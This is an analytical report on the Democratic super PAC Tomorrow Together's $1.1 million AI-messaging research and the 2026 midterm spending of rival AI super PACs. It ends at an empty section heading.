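# Tomorrow Together's research on how Democrats should talk to voters about AI

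## The November 2026 announcement and its background

Tomorrow Together is a US Democratic political group that campaigns for regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and of data centers, which house the computers that train AI systems and run them and other online services. On 13 November 2026, the group announced a research effort, initially costing $1.1 million, on how to talk with voters about AI ahead of the 2028 presidential election. Nicholas Riccardi of the Associated Press reported the launch in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), published by ABC News.

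The group had spent $6.5 million in that year's midterm elections on behalf of candidates who called for more regulation, and its initial research budget is about a sixth of that. But this kind of research costs much less than television time, and its results can guide much larger spending later.

The announcement came as Democrats met in Denver for What's Next, a conference that opened on 12 November, nine days after the midterm elections. The conference's website, Majority Democrats' *What's Next*, carries the label "Not an official party event", and a political committee called MD PAC sponsored the conference. The organizers wanted to bring together the people who had run, funded and made advertisements for the hard races, roughly the audience for messaging research. Democrats were celebrating their best electoral performance in 50 years, according to ABC News' *Democrats flock to Denver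 for a post-midterms introspection-turned-celebration* (2026). Sprunt (2026), in *'We can't let them down'*, described a party trying to decide its direction after sweeping victories.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November, leaving President Donald Trump with an opposition Congress for his last two years in office. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) gives an early count of at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts taken from Republicans. Franzen saw no single Democratic mandate on AI in those results, and the party has yet to settle what it wants to tell voters about AI. The research is supposed to fill roughly that gap.

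### Two purposes

Maddie Kriger, the group's chief program officer, gave two reasons for the work. She expected getting the subject right to be "critical to winning people's votes". She also thought the country might see "more and worse AI incidents in the next year", through accidents or misuse, and wanted the group to be ready to help people and take action if it did.

The two jobs call for somewhat different research. Researchers can test a message for 2028 over several rounds, against opposing arguments that are mostly known. An incident arrives without notice, so researchers can only describe an imaginary one in advance and ask people how they would respond. Their answers are weaker evidence of what they will think after a real incident, when the news is full of it and the other party has its own account of who is to blame.

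Kriger also does not define "incident" in her published remarks, and "take action" could mean anything from running an advertisement to pushing for a bill. Riccardi placed her comments in the context of new warnings about AI's risks to humans, as companies begin a phase of development in which AI will build new versions of itself. The Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (2026) describes a more specific plan in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. She is revising a bill to make AI developers report near misses as well as critical safety incidents, and to let the government pause a model whose developer had failed to control catastrophic risks. A sceptic could read Kriger's second purpose as preparation to campaign on a disaster. A group that expects disasters and wants laws against them would probably answer that such laws pass after a disaster has happened.

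### What the group had disclosed by early December

Little information about the research is public. The AP story that ABC News carried gives the starting budget, the general aim and Kriger's two reasons. It omits who will do the research, their methods, the timetable and whether the group will publish the results. Tomorrow Together may have issued a fuller statement, but none was easy to find in early December 2026.

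The missing information about methods matters because how much readers should trust the eventual findings depends heavily on the method used. A poll can show which of five statements people like best, but a statement can be popular without changing anybody's vote. To learn whether it changes votes, researchers have to show it to some people and not others, then compare the two groups. The $1.1 million could pay for either kind of study, or for a long series of focus groups.

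The timetable matters because the AI debate will be under way before the presidential campaign. Trahan argues that whoever wins in 2028 will have to start from what Congress has or hasn't done by then. Findings that arrive in early 2028 could help a presidential candidate but come too late for the fights over legislation in 2027. Tomorrow Together also has competition. Transformer, the AI news site that published Trahan's essay, describes a wave of campaigns and movements that want to influence the newly emboldened Democrats on AI.

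Whether the results will be public matters for trust, because a group that chooses which findings to release can leave out embarrassing ones. It also matters under election law.

### Super PACs and independent expenditures

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It mostly pays for independent expenditures, meaning uncoordinated spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate, such as attack advertisements. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that Tomorrow Together was spending $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators.

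The present campaign finance system dates from *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the Supreme Court held that political spending independent of a candidate is protected speech, even when a corporation does the spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that very large donors now affect who can run, who wins and what the winners do in office, and that much of the money passes through "dark money" groups, which do not disclose its source. The center directs this criticism at the AI industry, but the industry's opponents can use the same legal tools, and Tomorrow Together was one of several groups that tried to counter the industry's money in 2026.

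Under the rule against coordination, a valuable poll that an outside group privately gives to a campaign may count as a contribution. Publishing the findings online for anyone to read generally avoids this problem. So an outside group that wants candidates to use its conclusions has a reason to publish at least some of them, even though Republicans and AI companies will read them too.

### The Trump administration and state AI laws

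Much of the party conflict over AI has been about which level of government may regulate it. Preemption is when federal law overrides or blocks state law. Congress can preempt state law by setting a national standard that states may not add to, or by barring state regulation without setting a standard of its own.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a 10-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. According to Trahan, the White House then tried to put the same ban into a defense bill, and when that failed it ordered the Justice Department to take action against states that had passed AI protections. She says the ban would have wiped out an Illinois law that requires yearly independent safety audits of the leading AI developers, as well as two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

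The administration regards the AI industry as a national security priority and argues that state regulation threatens to stymie it, the California station KION reported. Leading the Future, a super PAC network with money from the AI industry, makes a similar argument for national standards and safeguards. It opposes policies that in its view stifle innovation or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). While still a senator, Vice President JD Vance argued that regulating too soon can shield established companies from new competitors.

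Trahan considers the China argument debunked because California's law on advanced AI has been in force since January 2026 and many of the world's top AI companies are still in the state. That seems premature. Their staying is evidence against the strongest predictions of harm, but less than a year under one state's law is a short trial, and the industry objects largely to many states legislating at once. The other side's weak point is that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without offering a national standard in exchange, so someone could accept the whole case for uniform rules and still have voted against it.

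As of late 2026, Trump's policy is to promote the AI industry and rely on companies' promises about safety. Franzen traces this policy from the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The plan called for faster infrastructure permits, fewer regulatory obstacles and more exports of American AI. Under the accord, companies run their own safeguards, with external audits and board oversight. The accord leaves room for later legislation but does not create a statutory regulator. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". This could slightly complicate message testing if the two parties go into 2028 using different terms for the technology.

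The administration has not left AI companies alone. After a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over restrictions involving autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon gave it a supply-chain designation that threatened its government business. A federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Not all Republicans agree with the president. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has distanced himself from Trump's position, and the bill that Trahan is now revising began as a joint effort with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

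### Why data centers became a local issue

Voters can have a more direct say over data centers than over how companies test AI models. A data center needs a site, a power supply and often a lot of water, and local officials usually have to approve at least some of that. Residents can attend the hearings, and in some places they can force a vote. In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers. According to Trahan, they chose limits in all but one.

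Supporters of data center construction point to investment and growth. Trump has put their case more harshly, warning that communities that reject data centers will end up "backwards and poor" (TechRadar, *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*). *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) collected other views from the week after the election. Critics of the new limits warned of damage to the wider economy. Politico's reporters thought the election results were unlikely to stop the spread of data centers, though they might make building more expensive or send companies to states with fewer restrictions. The issue also crosses party lines. On 11 November, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, backed a nationwide moratorium on data centers.

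Tomorrow Together campaigns on AI and data centers together, but voters may not see them as one subject. Someone can vote against a data center because of electricity bills or noise and have no opinion about safety audits for AI developers. Someone else may fear advanced AI but welcome the construction jobs. The research would need to measure how far concern about data centers leads to support for laws requiring AI safety audits.

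### Position and salience

A person's position on an issue is the side they take, and salience is how much the issue weighs in their vote. Someone can take a side on an issue without it affecting their vote at all. Most of the disagreement over how much AI can help Democrats as a campaign issue is about its salience.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 voters want stricter rules on AI and 300 do not, and a candidate comes out for stricter rules. If 2% of the 700 care enough to switch their votes to her, she gains 14 votes. If 10% of the 300 switch away from her, she loses 30. That is a net loss of 16 votes, even though 70% of voters agree with her. If the two percentages were reversed, she would gain 70 votes and lose 6. A poll that asks only which side voters are on would give the same result in both cases.

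Real figures from before the midterms show the same split. Fortune (2026) cited an NBC News poll from March in which 57% of voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits. It also cited a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor, who also spoke in Denver. In that survey, AI had gained more in importance to voters than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

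In November exit polling, 56% of voters called AI data centers a major factor in their vote for Congress. The issue may well have become more important to voters over the summer and autumn, but this result is hard to compare with the earlier ranking. In a ranking, voters had to weigh AI against prices, health care and other issues, while exit poll respondents could name as many major factors as they liked and had already voted when they were asked.

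If most people already favor regulation, a group that wants to win votes may gain less by persuading a few more of them than by making the existing majority care about the issue, or by convincing it that one party will act and the other will not. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, was talking about this difference between the parties when he said, in an AP story carried by ABC News, that AI had begun the election cycle as a "jump ball", with voters unsure whom to trust, and that Democrats now had the lead. His claim is about trust in the parties, and it could be true even if AI decided very few votes.

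## Who runs Tomorrow Together and who else spent on AI

Flaherty started Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy in September 2026, about two months before the midterms. They had worked in different parts of the party, Flaherty as President Joe Biden's digital strategy chief and Ganapathy as communications director for Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. They hoped to show their party that a populist stance against the technology industry wins votes, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Flaherty was also deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, according to AlterNet's *Democrats ignoring 'biggest political issue' of 2028 race*, an article about an essay in which he urged Democrats to prepare for AI as an issue.

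The founders took a public position on what works before announcing any research on it. They can still learn something, as long as the tests could prove them wrong.

### Legal form and donors

Tomorrow Together is a super PAC, according to the Politico report. It therefore has to report its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers US campaign finance law. Neither the Politico report, as Raw Story relayed it, nor the AP story on the research names a donor, and no filing that names one was easy to find in early December. (The AP story also twice reverses the group's name to "Together Tomorrow", which could mislead anyone searching the records.)

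Such committees use the FEC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* to file both a post-election report and a year-end report. In this cycle the post-election report was due on 3 December and covers money received through 23 November, and the year-end report is due on 31 January 2027. This calendar is convenient for a group that started so late, because the last regular report before the election covered only the period through 14 October, and voters could not look up anyone who gave after that date.

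Even a complete filing may not identify the original donors if their money came through a "dark money" nonprofit. It is also unclear from the AP story whether the super PAC or another entity will pay the $1.1 million research budget. If the super PAC pays, its reports should eventually list the polling and research firms it hired.

### Leading the Future

Other groups had already been spending on AI politics for a year when Tomorrow Together began. In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched Leading the Future, which became the largest AI super PAC network. It passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation.

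Leading the Future says its mission is to keep the United States the global leader in AI. In its launch statement, which Georgia CEO published as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), it also said it aimed to become the industry's "political and policy center of gravity". Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the group's main demand is one national framework in place of varying state laws.

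The group says it supports federal regulation, including measures to protect children and privacy. In May 2026 it endorsed three House Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, all of whom had called for some form of AI regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). Critics quoted by Common Dreams consider the group's support for regulation insincere, and the same article notes that Build American AI has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would preempt state AI laws. A group can support federal rules and also want them to replace stricter state ones, so the dispute is over how strict the federal rules would be.

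Leading the Future also argued, in a statement to Curi (2026) in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition because an AI bill will need 60 votes in the Senate. Neither party has held 60 Senate seats since early 2010. By October the network had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

Accounts of its fundraising differ widely. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) puts the total at more than $140 million, a figure that came from the group. NOTUS reported an earlier claim of $125 million for the second half of 2025, which included the affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The group told NOTUS that the whole network entered 2026 with $70 million in cash. An FEC (2026) filing shows $39.3 million for the lead committee alone on 1 January. The nonprofit could account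 for much of the gap, as could donations promised but not yet paid.

Citation Needed, a project of the technology critic Molly White that tracks the filings, counted $75.8 million raised by the three super PACs as of July. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, bringing these gifts to nearly the whole sum. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives a higher total of $125 million, citing FEC filings. But Koltai also finds that the lead committee had paid out about $52 million, and Stan reports that the network finished with just over $20 million, which together suggest receipts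 of roughly $75 million. The lower total is probably the better guide to what the super PACs could spend on elections.

The firms the network paid are harder to identify. In May, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending to a Delaware corporation. Both corporations gave mail centers as their official locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Campaign Legal Center argues that these payments hide which pollsters, consultants and advertising firms did the work. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal, and as of late October the FEC lacked the quorum to act on the complaint.

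### Greg Brockman's withdrawal

The Brockmans had promised $50 million in all, according to the super PAC's account, cited in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). They gave the first half in 2025. Around the end of September 2026, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the second half and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). He declined to make a second gift and did not take back the first, though some later coverage describes him as pulling $25 million out of the super PAC.

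Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, says he did so because of pressure from OpenAI employees, and draws on their internal messages. Curi also reports that an internal revolt was part of the reason. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that by July seven employees had already given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC on the opposing side.

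### Public First, Guardrails Alliance and other spenders

Public First started as a response to Leading the Future and supports stronger AI safeguards. It has a similar structure, with one super PAC for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, does not have to disclose its donors. Anthropic has announced gifts of $40 million to the nonprofit, on the condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave its lead super PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

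Anthropic's condition probably limits its influence on elections less than it seems to. According to Koltai's figures, the nonprofit passed $24.3 million to the network's super PACs. Even if all of that came from other donors, the nonprofit can pay for its policy work with Anthropic's $40 million, which leaves more of its other money for campaigns. Outsiders cannot check the split. Critics also suspect that Anthropic favors rules that would help its own business. White told Michigan Public that the conflict between the networks mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

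Guardrails Alliance is smaller and less closely tied to the companies' leadership. Democratic organizers founded it, and it launched in June 2026 with money from technology workers, labor unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026). Its aims include workers' rights as well as AI safety rules. In October it announced $1.2 million in advertising against three House candidates Leading the Future had supported: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California.

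Guardrails Alliance targeted Gomez, a Democrat, while Tomorrow Together's announced targets were all Republicans. Some Democrats warned that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. That risk was small in Gomez's district, where his opponent was a democratic socialist, but it could be serious in a close race between the parties. Tomorrow Together's approach also has a drawback, since a bill to regulate AI will need Republican votes.

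Other groups planned to spend similar amounts. A former Trump White House aide announced a $100 million campaign for the president's AI agenda through the Innovation Council, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Meta funded super PACs in Texas and California. Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors includes Anthropic's gifts, so not all of that money came from opponents of strict regulation. AI safety advocates spent $48 million on races in both parties, according to a count Curi published in mid-October.

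The table compares the four groups. The July spending figures are Citation Needed's, and all dates are in 2026.

| Group | Known donors | Stated aim | Money raised | Election spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | One national framework for AI | Over $140 million by its own count (reported 7 October) | $24.7 million by July; about $10 million more in the general election (reported 5 November) |
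| Public First | Anthropic, to the nonprofit only; Dario Amodei; technology employees | Stronger AI safeguards | $40 million from Anthropic (reported 2 November); full total undisclosed | $20.8 million by July; $1.1 million in the general election by 26 October |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, unions, parents | AI safety rules and workers' rights | $11.7 million, including its nonprofit (reported 14 October) | $1.2 million planned for the general election (announced 7 October) |
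| Tomorrow Together | None named in press coverage by mid-November | Limits on AI and data centers | Not known | $6.5 million (reported 13 November) |

According to White's tracker, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Tomorrow Together's $6.5 million is about a twelfth of that.

### A strategy from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, the super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections, and the two share a strategist. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) explains that an industry using this approach builds a very large fund, supports friendly candidates in both parties and spends heavily to punish a few who favor strict regulation. The spending is mainly meant to deter other candidates. A candidate who sees a colleague lose after millions of dollars in attacks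 may decide that a tough bill is not worth the risk, so the industry never has to spend anything against her.

The advertisements do not need to mention AI, and it is usually better for the sponsor if they don't. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns in the 2026 midterms and found that AI money often paid for messages about other subjects. Think Big promoted a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Money from Leading the Future paid for both messages. Public First's affiliates also praised a Republican and a Democrat in Texas without mentioning AI.

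This strategy works best when few voters care about the underlying issue. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* points out that only a small minority of Americans owned the product Fairshake was defending, whereas the AI industry faces populist anger that has grown faster than many in either party expected. The crypto industry could spend millions on an issue that hardly affected most people's votes, but an AI group that spends millions risks making its money an issue, especially if opponents tell voters where it came from. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign with more than 50 allied organizations, asks politicians to pledge to refuse Leading the Future's support.

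The threat can also prompt donations to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates because he did not want a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to frighten politicians into silence.

### The Bores primary

The biggest test of the strategy came in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had worked at the data company Palantir and co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Think Big called his legislation "ideological and politically motivated". Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and Leading the Future donor, said legislators like Bores would "make us lose to China".

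Sledge found that the two large networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan's later figures are a little higher, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him. A separate super PAC, started by the crypto investor Chris Larsen, spent nearly $2 million supporting him.

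Bores, the candidate Leading the Future most wanted to beat, lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry could hardly count on a friendlier vote in Congress. The result doesn't show that the attacks decided the race, since Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents and the candidates differed in many other ways. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Other legislators could see that a sponsor of AI rules had lost after millions of dollars in attacks, but also that a target might expect a great deal of money in his defense.

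### Why the large networks held back in the general election

After the primaries both networks cut their spending sharply. By 26 October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records and independent race ratings. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31% of it in competitive races, and Public First $1.1 million. On those figures, 5% is about $3 million. Tomorrow Together, then less than two months old, had committed $4 million to its first campaign, against four House Republicans in close races, which was more than the two networks together had spent on contested seats.

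The networks' spending changed somewhat in the final days. Leading the Future's affiliates ended up spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who lost. That was nearly half of their roughly $10 million in general election spending, but only about 6% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent over the whole cycle.

Two opponents of Leading the Future gave different reasons for the retreat. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centers and AI systems that threaten jobs. A Public First spokesman said that Leading the Future was "going dark" because its biggest backers were leaving. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

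Leading the Future had enough money to spend far more in close races, even without Brockman's second gift, but chose not to. The network reported $34 million in cash in October and had just over $20 million left after the election. Public opinion may well be why it held back, especially as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

But spending on safe seats also makes sense for a group that wants allies in both parties. Members in safe seats will probably still be in Congress when it votes on AI. Helping them angers neither party's leaders, whereas spending in a close race helps one party toward a majority. This fits what Leading the Future says about needing 60 votes in the Senate.

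Public First was on the more popular side of the issue, so its retreat needs a different explanation. It may have run short of money. The network had spent heavily on Bores, and at the end of June, Jobs and Democracy had about $1.3 million left and Defending Our Values had less than $315,000. The network's nonprofit could have sent more, but the amount it had available for elections is not public.

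## The group's midterm advertisements

Tomorrow Together announced two advertising campaigns in the last three weeks before the election. It spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans in close races: Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan. Gold reported on 23 October that it also spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. The total matches the $6.5 million that AP reported after the election.

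### Announced and actual spending

Two October reports of a House campaign almost certainly describe the same one. On 13 October, Raw Story relayed Politico's report of a $4 million campaign, and on 29 October *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reported what looked like a new one. The sum, the four targets and the vote the advertisements attack all match, and a second $4 million would have brought the group's total to $10.5 million.

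Five days before the election, Curi wrote that the group "plans to run" the advertisements, but Politico had reported the spending more than two weeks earlier. Some of the advertisements may already have been on the air, and the group may have offered Axios its polling as a new reason to cover them. If most of the advertising started at the end of October, many people had voted before they could see it.

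AP's $6.5 million figure exactly matches the total of the two announced budgets, so it may reflect planned rather than actual spending. FEC filings should show which. In the last 20 days before an election, a super PAC generally has to report any independent expenditure of $1,000 or more within 24 hours, naming the candidate and stating whether the money supported or opposed them. Neither AP nor Axios cites such filings for Tomorrow Together. Until someone compares the filings with the announcements, it is safer to treat the figure as what the group said it would spend.

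The filings would also show how the group classified the money. According to the AP story that ABC News carried, it spent the $6.5 million "on behalf of candidates calling for more regulation", but Politico and Axios describe attacks on those candidates' opponents. An FEC report would normally list such an advertisement against Van Orden as spending to oppose him, not as spending to support Rebecca Cooke, his Democratic challenger. AP's wording describes the purpose of the money well enough, and a lot of outside spending in close races helps a candidate by attacking the opponent. By late October, outside groups had reported spending $11.4 million to support Sherrod Brown, Husted's Democratic opponent, and $112.3 million to oppose Husted, according to Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026 ads* (2026), a political advertising tracker that draws on FEC reports.

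The difference between attack ads and supportive ads matters for the later research because an attack ad may not mention the Democrat's plans. It could make voters trust a Republican less on AI without giving them a reason to trust a Democrat more, and a Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 will probably need to do both.

The group was also a minor advertiser in Ohio. Semblen's totals for and against the two candidates add up to about $360 million in outside spending. Even if Tomorrow Together had spent its whole Senate budget in Ohio and nothing in Kansas, it would have accounted for 0.7% of that. The group was probably a larger presence in its House races. An even split of its House budget would have given each district $1 million, though the coverage does not say how the group divided the money.

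### The vote the House advertisements attacked

The moratorium on state AI laws, a provision of President Trump's main tax and spending bill, would have barred states for 10 years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The exceptions included general laws that treated AI like other technologies. All four House members whom Tomorrow Together later attacked voted for the bill in May 2025.

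Opposition to the moratorium came quickly from both parties. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, and even its chief sponsor there, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, voted with the majority. The House then passed the Senate's version, so the moratorium never took effect.

According to Raw Story, Republicans argued that without it companies would face a patchwork of state rules and innovation would suffer. The argument starts from the fact that an AI company usually offers the same model in every state. If one state requires yearly audits, another wants a different set of disclosures and a third has its own definition of a high-risk system, the company must satisfy all of them or maintain separate versions. Lawyers and auditors take a larger share of a start-up's revenue than of Google's, so many overlapping laws may protect the biggest companies. And if every company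 builds to the strictest law, legislators in California or New York are in effect making policy for people in Ohio who never voted for them.

Opponents point to the lack of a national standard and reply that states can try different rules for Congress to copy or avoid. Companies cope with varying state laws in other areas, such as the separate rules each of the 50 states has for notifying people whose personal data has been stolen. But businesses have complained about those differences for years, so the example supports both sides.

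The patchwork argument seems strongest for rules on how companies build and test their models, since the product is the same everywhere. It is weaker for rules on who may use a chatbot and what it may offer them, because online companies already adjust their services by location and age. Voters may have heard the argument from the industry. In October 2025, the industry-backed group Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal instead of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

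### Is it fair to blame members for one provision?

The four Republicans have a reasonable complaint, because a yes vote on the bill is weak evidence of what a member thought about AI. The bill covered taxes, health care, immigration and much else, and the House held no separate floor vote on the moratorium, so a member who disliked it but wanted the tax cuts had to accept both or reject both. Some members did not know the moratorium was in the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, said after voting for the bill that she had missed the provision and would have voted no if she had seen it.

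On the other side, the bill passed by 215 votes to 214, so any one of the four could have threatened to sink it unless the leadership dropped the moratorium. Other members did use the narrow margin to win changes they cared about. Legislators also tend to claim credit for the popular parts of large bills, so it seems fair to hold them responsible for the unpopular parts.

On balance, the attack is fair if the advertisement describes the vote accurately. An advertisement can accurately say that each of the four Republicans voted for a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for 10 years. It would be misleading to say that they blocked state safety laws, because the moratorium never became law. Raw Story describes some of the advertisements as criticizing the Republicans "for blocking state-level safety laws", but that is the article's wording, and the scripts may have been more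 careful.

Congress was likely to consider preempting state AI laws again, so it was more useful for voters in 2026 to know whether these members still supported doing so. Their campaigns did not immediately respond to Politico's request for comment.

### What the advertisements said

The best available description of the House advertisements is Politico's, as relayed by Raw Story. Some versions warned that AI chatbots could leave children "groomed" and "manipulated", then turned to the Republicans' vote. Others linked the vote to fears about data centers, job losses and "the end of the world". They closed with the line "Lining their pockets, emptying yours."

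The themes differ a good deal in how much they have to do with the moratorium.

The theme of chatbots and children fits the moratorium most closely, because the moratorium would have stopped state laws written specifically for chatbots that act as companions to teenagers. The advertiser also does not have to explain preemption, since a parent who has never heard the word can understand that a state wanted to protect children and a politician voted against letting it.

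The moratorium was less closely connected to job losses. It covered automated decision systems, so it would have applied to state rules on software that screens job applicants. But most people who worry about AI and jobs fear that a company will replace them with AI, and states had few if any laws to prevent that.

The data center theme has the least to do with the vote. The moratorium dealt with AI models and systems, so a town could still have used its zoning rules to reject a data center. The theme was also a slightly odd choice because, according to Curi, voters in the group's own polling by Workbench Strategy were more concerned about efforts to block state AI regulation than about data center controversies. The group probably chose it because voters can picture a data center more easily than a vote on preemption.

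"The end of the world" is more relevant to the moratorium than data centers are, though it sounds like the most extreme of the four. Two of the state laws that the moratorium would have overridden, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, address catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, which falls far short of preventing the end of the world, and the advertisement leaves viewers to work out the connection.

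Some Democratic strategists would encourage the group to go further in this direction. Shor, the data analyst who spoke in Denver, pointed to a spike in fears that AI could cause catastrophic harm. He predicted "enormous dividends" for the first politicians who could talk about AI in a "sci-fi register".

The closing line doesn't mention AI. It combines a complaint about the cost of living with an accusation that politicians serve the rich, and it would work equally well in an advertisement about drug companies or oil. Other campaigns had tied data centers to the same accusation. In an advertisement, Brown's side in Ohio called Husted "the face of data centers" and asked who he was really working for, according to WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026).

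In Georgia's race for governor, advertisers had spent $12.8 million by early September on nine advertisements that mentioned data centers, about twice Tomorrow Together's budget for all six of its races. Six of the nine opposed Burt Jones, the lieutenant governor, who lost the Republican runoff in June, so much of the money went into the contest for the Republican nomination. Some of the advertisements against Jones used data centers to illustrate his alleged corruption, according to MPR News' *Politics and Election News* (2026).

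All this makes the advertisements harder to learn from. If one of them won votes, it may have been because people distrust AI, or because they distrust politicians who seem beholden to large companies, of which AI companies are only the latest example. These explanations would lead to different campaigns in 2028. If the second is right, a candidate could say very little about AI policy and still get most of the benefit.

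### The Senate advertisements

The group needed a different attack for its Senate campaign. Husted and Marshall had both voted to remove the moratorium, as had every other senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina. An advertisement accusing them of voting to block state AI laws in 2025 would have been false or, at best, very selective. There is little public record of what the group said about them instead.

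In Ohio, the obvious subject was data centers, over which Husted had been under attack for months. Brown called him the "point man" for more than 230 new data centers in the state. Brown's supporters spent millions of dollars on the theme, blaming Husted for over $2.5 billion in corporate tax breaks and for higher electric bills. Both candidates had changed their positions on data centers, which WYSU said had been noncontroversial for years.

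Republicans thought the attack was working. In August, Zhang (2026) reported in *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred* that the party's Senate campaign committee had written that support for data centers had become an "anchor" on its Ohio campaign. The committee wanted AI companies to improve the image of data centers, but it had little reason to exaggerate its own candidate's weakness to the public, since the memo became public only through a leak.

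When Tomorrow Together arrived in Ohio in late October, voters there had already heard the argument against Husted many times, and early in-person voting had been open since 6 October. The group could add to this campaign, but it was unlikely to learn there how voters respond when they first hear about the issue.

Kansas would have been a cleaner place to test an AI message if Marshall's opponent had not already had a very strong message on another subject. In September, Adam Hamilton, a megachurch pastor and the Democratic candidate, ran an advertisement based on reports that Marshall, as a doctor, had sued hundreds of patients over medical debts and had dozens of them arrested. In it, a woman described being arrested over a missed $50 payment while eight months pregnant. Political commentators quoted in *'Absolutely brutal': Jaws drop as GOP senator bludgeoned by 'killer' ad* (Chapman,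 2026) thought the advertisement was devastating. An AI advertisement in Kansas had to compete with it for voters' attention, and a policy dispute is at a disadvantage against such a personal story.

### What kind of experiment?

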